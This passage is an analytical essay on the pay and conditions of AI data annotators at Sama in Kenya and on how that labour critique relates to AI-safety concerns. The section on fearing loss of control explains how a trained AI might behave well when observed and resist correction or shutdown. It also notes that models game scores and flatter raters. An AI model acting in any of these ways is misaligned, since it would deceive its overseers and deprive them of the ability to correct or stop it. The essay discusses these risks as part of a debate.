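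The article compares annotators' pay with that of directors in North America, who earn over $300,000 by Glassdoor's estimate, or about 125 times as much. It contains no financial accounts for Sama. Its claim of a "large transfer of value" to managers and investors is plausible, but nobody outside the company can say how large the transfer is.

Anyone making the argument from competition also has to explain why Sama improved conditions within months of seeing the findings. Muldoon and colleagues credit both its wish to avoid bad publicity and its investors' willingness to accept slower returns. So competition limits what a centre can offer, but Sama evidently had not reached that limit in 2023.

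### From 0 to 5 to 3

Fairwork first assessed Sama in August 2023 and gave it no points out of ten. By December, Sama had made 24 changes and its score had risen to five. It promised to pay everyone the living wage before bonuses, a rise of up to 15 per cent for about 4,000 workers. The annotator with the payslip would have needed a rise of just over 15 per cent to reach that wage. Sama also promised to give one-year contracts on long projects and to end unpaid overtime and screen monitoring.

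Fairwork (2025) then checked whether these promises had been kept. Sama took part but did not allow site visits or a survey of all staff, so the researchers found 32 workers through unions, worker groups and social media. Fairwork gave Sama a new score of 3.

| Principle (two points each) | August 2023 | December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
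| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Some gains lasted. The screen-monitoring software was gone, and contracts now ran at least as long as the project a worker was assigned to. But one-year contracts had not become the default, no worker had a permanent contract, and Sama still benched people without pay. Workers again reported unpaid overtime, and during the assessment Sama rewrote its policy so that meetings and corrections counted as paid time.

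Sama lost the living-wage point even though its minimum pay in Kenya had risen to 30,805 shillings, about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork objected that Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants. If Sama had calculated the 2022 benchmark the same way, the annotator's real shortfall was more than 13 per cent.

The drop in score from 5 to 3 probably exaggerates the decline, because in 2023 Fairwork gave points for some commitments that Sama had only just made, and in 2025 it wanted proof of results. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 commitments. Even so, the history suggests that a promise to researchers is weak evidence of improvement until someone independent checks that it was kept.

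A good score also cannot protect workers from the loss of a client. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had recorded. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work.

### Courts, unions and laws

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting, as Perrigo (2022) reported in *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya*. In March 2023, 185 moderators brought another case. They say that Sama sacked them and that Majorel, the firm that took over the Facebook contract, then blacklisted them. They want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to the Associated Press.

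Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, since it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024. The ruling matters well beyond Facebook because outsourced workers have no contract with the client, but it settled only where the moderators could sue. Settlement talks had already failed, and in February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in both cases, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Nearly four years after Motaung sued, neither case had come to trial. Thirty former moderators have since filed a separate claim for 3.6 billion shillings, which Muthoni describes in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

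A judgment about different workers may prove more useful to annotators. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal held that employers can't use repeated short-term contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff, as Kamau (2026) explains in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*. The employer in that case was a county government, and Sama could argue that its contracts are short because its clients' projects are short. But an annotator whose contract has been renewed for years now has a stronger case.

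Organising has gone further outside Sama than inside it. More than 150 moderators and data workers agreed in 2023 to form a union, and the Columbia Journalism Review partly credits Perrigo's reporting. Sama now has a written policy of respecting the right to join a union, but in 2025 it recognised no independent body of workers. One employee told Fairwork that free speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

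Muldoon and colleagues put more hope in laws that bind the client. Their example is Germany's Supply Chain Act, which took effect in January 2023. It required companies to look for human-rights risks among their suppliers and allowed fines of up to €8 million. A German car maker would at least have had to find out who labelled its images and on what terms. But the Act required reasonable efforts rather than results, and a company could make such efforts without paying more for the work.

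In Kenya, by contrast, parliament was considering a bill in late 2025 that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations, and 35 tech workers had gone to court to challenge it. The government has promised a million jobs in digital services and wants to attract the companies that would provide them. If the bill passes, workers at centres like Sama's will depend even more on courts and regulators in the countries where the clients are based.

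## How the labour critique differs from AI-safety views of risk

On the AI-safety view, the main risk is that very capable systems escape human control or cause a catastrophe. That might still happen even if all the problems in the last section were fixed and every annotator in Nairobi earned a living wage. Two of the three people who wrote *Feeding the Machine* have said publicly that attention should go to issues other than this risk.

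Muldoon says that AI boosterism and "doomerism" go hand in hand, and that people should attend to the harms AI does now. The reasoning seems to be that boosters and doomers both describe AI as almost supernaturally powerful, and neither mentions the annotators. Muldoon told Jaffe, in *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, that Silicon Valley executives would like the public to see AI as "akin to magic". Graham said more bluntly, in the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), that much of the discussion has been about existential risks in the medium or long term, but "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present".

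Cant doesn't appear to have said anything in public about existential risk. Cant's website, Strategy of Refusal, says that Cant now works as an organiser for the National Education Union, and the recent work it lists is mostly about strikes and workplaces. *AI for Fair Work*, a 2022 report on AI at work by Cant, Graham and colleagues, comes closest to a statement on the subject. Its introduction says that AI brings "both opportunities and threats" and complains that academics and policymakers have largely ignored the workplace. Someone who fears extinction could agree with that complaint.

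### The People's AI Summit

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that focused mainly on the most advanced systems. Two days before it opened, The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, streamed a rival event called the People's AI Summit. The speakers included Deb Raji, a computer scientist who studies biased algorithms, and Gale Anne Hurd, who produced *The Terminator*.

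The organisers' press release, The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), named four dangers that they thought the government was neglecting:

- threats to privacy and online safety
- monopoly and the loss of jobs
- disinformation in the 2024 elections
- discrimination

They wanted governments to break up monopolies and regulate to protect privacy, safety and equal treatment. They also wanted platforms to take emergency measures against election disinformation. Cori Crider, a lawyer who ran the campaign group Foxglove, told the prime minister to stop "rabbiting on about killer robots" and pass a competition law.

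The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* lists none of the book's authors among the speakers, and the four dangers do not include the pay and conditions of annotators or moderators. Because there are many present harms to campaign about, a people's summit can overlook data workers as easily as a government one can.

More than 100 organisations signed an open letter saying that the official summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The TUC, the British union federation, helped to coordinate the letter. The union position was milder than Graham's. Mary Towers, who explained it to the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that the risks of artificial general intelligence deserved attention, so long as the government didn't overlook immediate risks as a result.

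### The argument for fearing loss of control

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares started from the companies' stated goal of building AI that can "exceed us in all mental tasks".

When an ordinary program goes wrong, a programmer can find the faulty instruction and correct it, as programmers did with the Y2K bug. Soares agreed with Mounk, a political writer, that AI is different in principle. Instead of writing instructions, developers train the system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and nobody can yet reliably read its aims from those numbers.

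A high score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A system might learn to help people, or it might learn to do whatever earns the score, and both can look the same in a test. Being corrected or switched off would interfere with almost any aim the developers didn't intend, so a capable enough system with such an aim would have a reason to behave well under observation and to resist control once it could. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

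Like Soares, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, regards an AI takeover as a real possibility.

Milder versions of the problem are already familiar. Models trained to earn a score have earned it without doing the task, and models trained on human ratings tend to flatter the people they talk to. Both cases show that training on a score can produce behaviour nobody intended, though neither amounts to a hidden aim, let alone a takeover.

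### Is AI "people"?

Muldoon responds to talk of autonomous machines by saying that AI is "people". *Feeding the Machine* similarly says that AI would stop functioning without human labour. The passage, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, counts coding, repairing servers and "creating new paintings and literature" as human labour. With such a broad definition, the claim is almost certainly true, but it is also true of a steelworks.

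If every data annotator stopped work tonight, ChatGPT would still answer questions tomorrow, because a trained model is a file of numbers that can run without further annotation. Its answers would slowly go out of date, and the annotators could delay the next model. Einar and the other data-centre technicians could stop ChatGPT much sooner.

In 2019 the analyst firm Cognilytica estimated that data work took 80 per cent of the time spent on a machine-learning project, but this much-repeated figure overstates how much of a project data labellers could hold up. Labelling was only about a quarter of the total time. The rest of the data work was finding, gathering, cleaning and expanding the data, much of which is engineers' work. The estimate is also from before ChatGPT, when a typical company trained a small model on labelled examples. A large language model learns first from enormous quantities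 of unlabelled text.

Developers have since reduced the need for labels in the later stages too. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes giving a language model mathematics and programming problems and using software to check its answers. Nobody showed the model worked solutions or rated its attempts at this stage, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. *Kimi K2* (2025), from another Chinese company, Moonshot, describes a model that practised with more than 20,000 invented software tools and ranked its own answers against written standards.

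Both projects still relied on people. DeepSeek's model reasoned in a barely readable mixture of languages, so human annotators tidied up examples for the released version. Moonshot's data team wrote some of the standards. Both models also first learned from text written by people who mostly weren't asked or paid for its use. Laura makes the same complaint about her voice recordings.

Automatic checking works best where software can verify the answer. Companies are hiring experts for much of the rest. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertised for biologists, Malay speakers and people who could discuss code in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour, according to an AFP report published in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP that new models would need human-verified data for as long as AI learns from data. A consultancy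 expected the labelling market to grow from $3.8 billion in 2024 to more than $17 billion within five years.

That forecast is good evidence that companies still need people, but it is a poor guide to how many. An hour of the biologist's time costs around thirty or forty times as much as an hour of Anita's, so spending could quadruple while the number of workers fell. Gray and Suri's prediction that automation keeps creating new work for people has held up fairly well so far, but the new work may require skills that someone who draws boxes for a living doesn't have.

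AI systems do far more without help than they did when the book came out. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Muldoon is right about how AI gets made, but its dependence on human labour is a weak reply to Soares. A system could be built entirely by human labour and still be hard to control afterwards. The dependence would be reassuring if it gave people a reliable way to stop a dangerous system. Annotators have no such power over a model that is already running, though technicians and power engineers do, at least while they know that something is wrong.

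### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their predictions in advance, then showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of harm to society today, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

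This counts against the simplest version of Muldoon's complaint, that frightening stories drive ordinary problems out of the public's mind. It can't settle whether those stories also distract governments, because a survey participant can worry about two things at once, while ministers have limited time and research funders have limited money. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of news coverage. And somebody who worries about biased software may never have thought about who labelled the data.

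The evidence that worry about extinction has distracted lawmakers and funders from labour issues is mostly anecdotal. The guest list at the Bletchley Park summit supports the unions' complaint. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defends the summit as "much better than nothing" and argues that the real alternative was no summit at all. If so, workers lost little because of the summit. To show distraction, someone would have to find a labour inquiry or a grant that would have gone ahead if officials had been less worried about extinction.

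*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how public discussion moved on from extinction after 2023 as people turned to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This lull is a rough test of whether talk of extinction had drawn attention away from the people who label the data, and they don't seem to have received more attention since.

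Muldoon is also suspicious of the companies' motives, since calling a product dangerously powerful is a way of praising it. Jon Bateman made a similar point to Soares in the Carnegie interview, saying many people regard talk of superhuman AI as a story for investors. Soares answered that the institute had been working on the problem before these companies existed. His answer shows that he isn't repeating their advertising, but the companies may still be using such talk to promote their products.

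The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at the leading laboratories off the record, offers better evidence about the companies. Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, and that most people Sun knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years. The researchers could be sincere and still wrong, but people have little reason to advertise in private, so "doomerism" is hard to dismiss as marketing.

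### Who should act

Muldoon, Graham and Cant want workers to organise and client companies to be accountable for their suppliers. Britain's Institute for Public Policy Research applies similar thinking to people who have to work with AI. Its *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, or even negotiate with, their staff about it. It also proposes new bargaining rights for unions.

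Safety researchers usually look to independent evaluators, governments and the laboratories to reduce risk, because the dangers they expect may be hard to detect. An annotator on a one-week contract knows what is wrong but lacks the power to change it. If a system behaves well only when observed, however, nobody may know that anything is wrong. Finding out requires access to the model and skill in testing it, which a union of data workers does not have.

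Labour reform and AI safety face much the same obstacle. A country that improves annotators' conditions can lose their jobs to another country, and a laboratory that stops to make a model safer can lose its lead to a competitor. Whoever acts alone loses out and achieves little, which is a good reason for rules that cover everyone. The Citizens and their guests distrusted voluntary commitments by technology companies, and someone who fears an AI takeover has at least as much reason to distrust them.

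Remedies for one problem could still leave the other unsolved. Evaluators might certify that a model is safe even though its annotators earn a dollar an hour, and a company that pays all its annotators well could build something it can't control.

### What the two camps share

Labour critics and the AI-safety community can agree most easily on corporate power. Sun describes a growing American coalition of unions, environmentalists and social conservatives whose main motive is distrust of concentrated corporate power. The safety community is divided over whether such a coalition would help or would distract from the largest risks. The second view reverses the labour critics' argument that safety concerns are a distraction.

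One contribution to that debate, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, discusses a book by the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur", and a person forced to assist a machine a "reverse centaur". Alex, in the Coventry warehouse, is a reverse centaur. The post praises Doctorow's account of who controls AI but objects to treating it as evidence that "catastrophic risk is imaginary". That objection seems right, and it applies to Muldoon as well, because if a few companies answer to nobody, there is more reason to worry about what they build.

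The labour critique also connects to AI safety in a more practical way, because models are trained to get high ratings from graders, and some of those graders are badly paid people working in a hurry. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, with 15 longer interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work.

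A union helped to run this survey and its sample is small, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. Still, it is plausible that raters who have no time to check answers tend to approve those that look right, and that a model trained on their ratings learns to produce answers that look right whether or not they are. If so, paying for raters to have more time and training would improve safety as well as working conditions. It wouldn't fully solve the safety problem, because even careful raters can't always judge answers that are beyond human experts.

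Craig Gent, who studies software that manages workers, told Jaffe that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned the United Auto Workers about automation in about 1949. Wiener wrote to the union's head, Walter Reuther, and urged the union either to make the new technology its business or to campaign for its suppression. Reuther did neither, and the union's 1950 agreement, the "Treaty of Detroit", won good pay and conditions but left managers in charge of how the work was done.

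Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose something close to Wiener's second option, a lasting international ban on frontier AI research to protect humanity from extinction. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can explain away a small accident, that a large one may come too late, and that there may be no warning at all. They think mass unemployment is harder to explain away. Unions have members in many countries and could demand a ban to save jobs, and the ban would reduce the risk of extinction as a side effect.

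The plan works only if jobs disappear quickly. If they disappear gradually, people find other work, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and those who lose out blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that safety campaigners might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections or a basic income. They admit that this is "ethically dubious" and that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI.

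This part of the plan would probably wreck the rest. Unions exist to win the protections that the campaigners would oppose, and few would work with allies who had wanted their members to suffer. Sterri and Skjelbred see the difficulty and imagine one group speeding up automation while another builds the coalition, but they concede that this scheme, which they have now published, might collapse if the public learned of it.

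A labour campaign for a ban doesn't need the acceleration, though, if automation is coming quickly anyway. Timing is a harder problem. Sterri and Skjelbred expect widespread job losses before the most dangerous systems arrive, because investors will want profits along the way. But they also observe that businesses have adopted AI slowly so far, so the dangerous systems could still come first. Sun points out that most white-collar workers, unlike the factory workers of the last century, have no union, so many of those who lose their jobs first may be the hardest to organise.

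Data workers would have mixed feelings about such a campaign. In the American survey, 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace their own. A ban on frontier research would remove that threat, but it would also end some of their current paid work.
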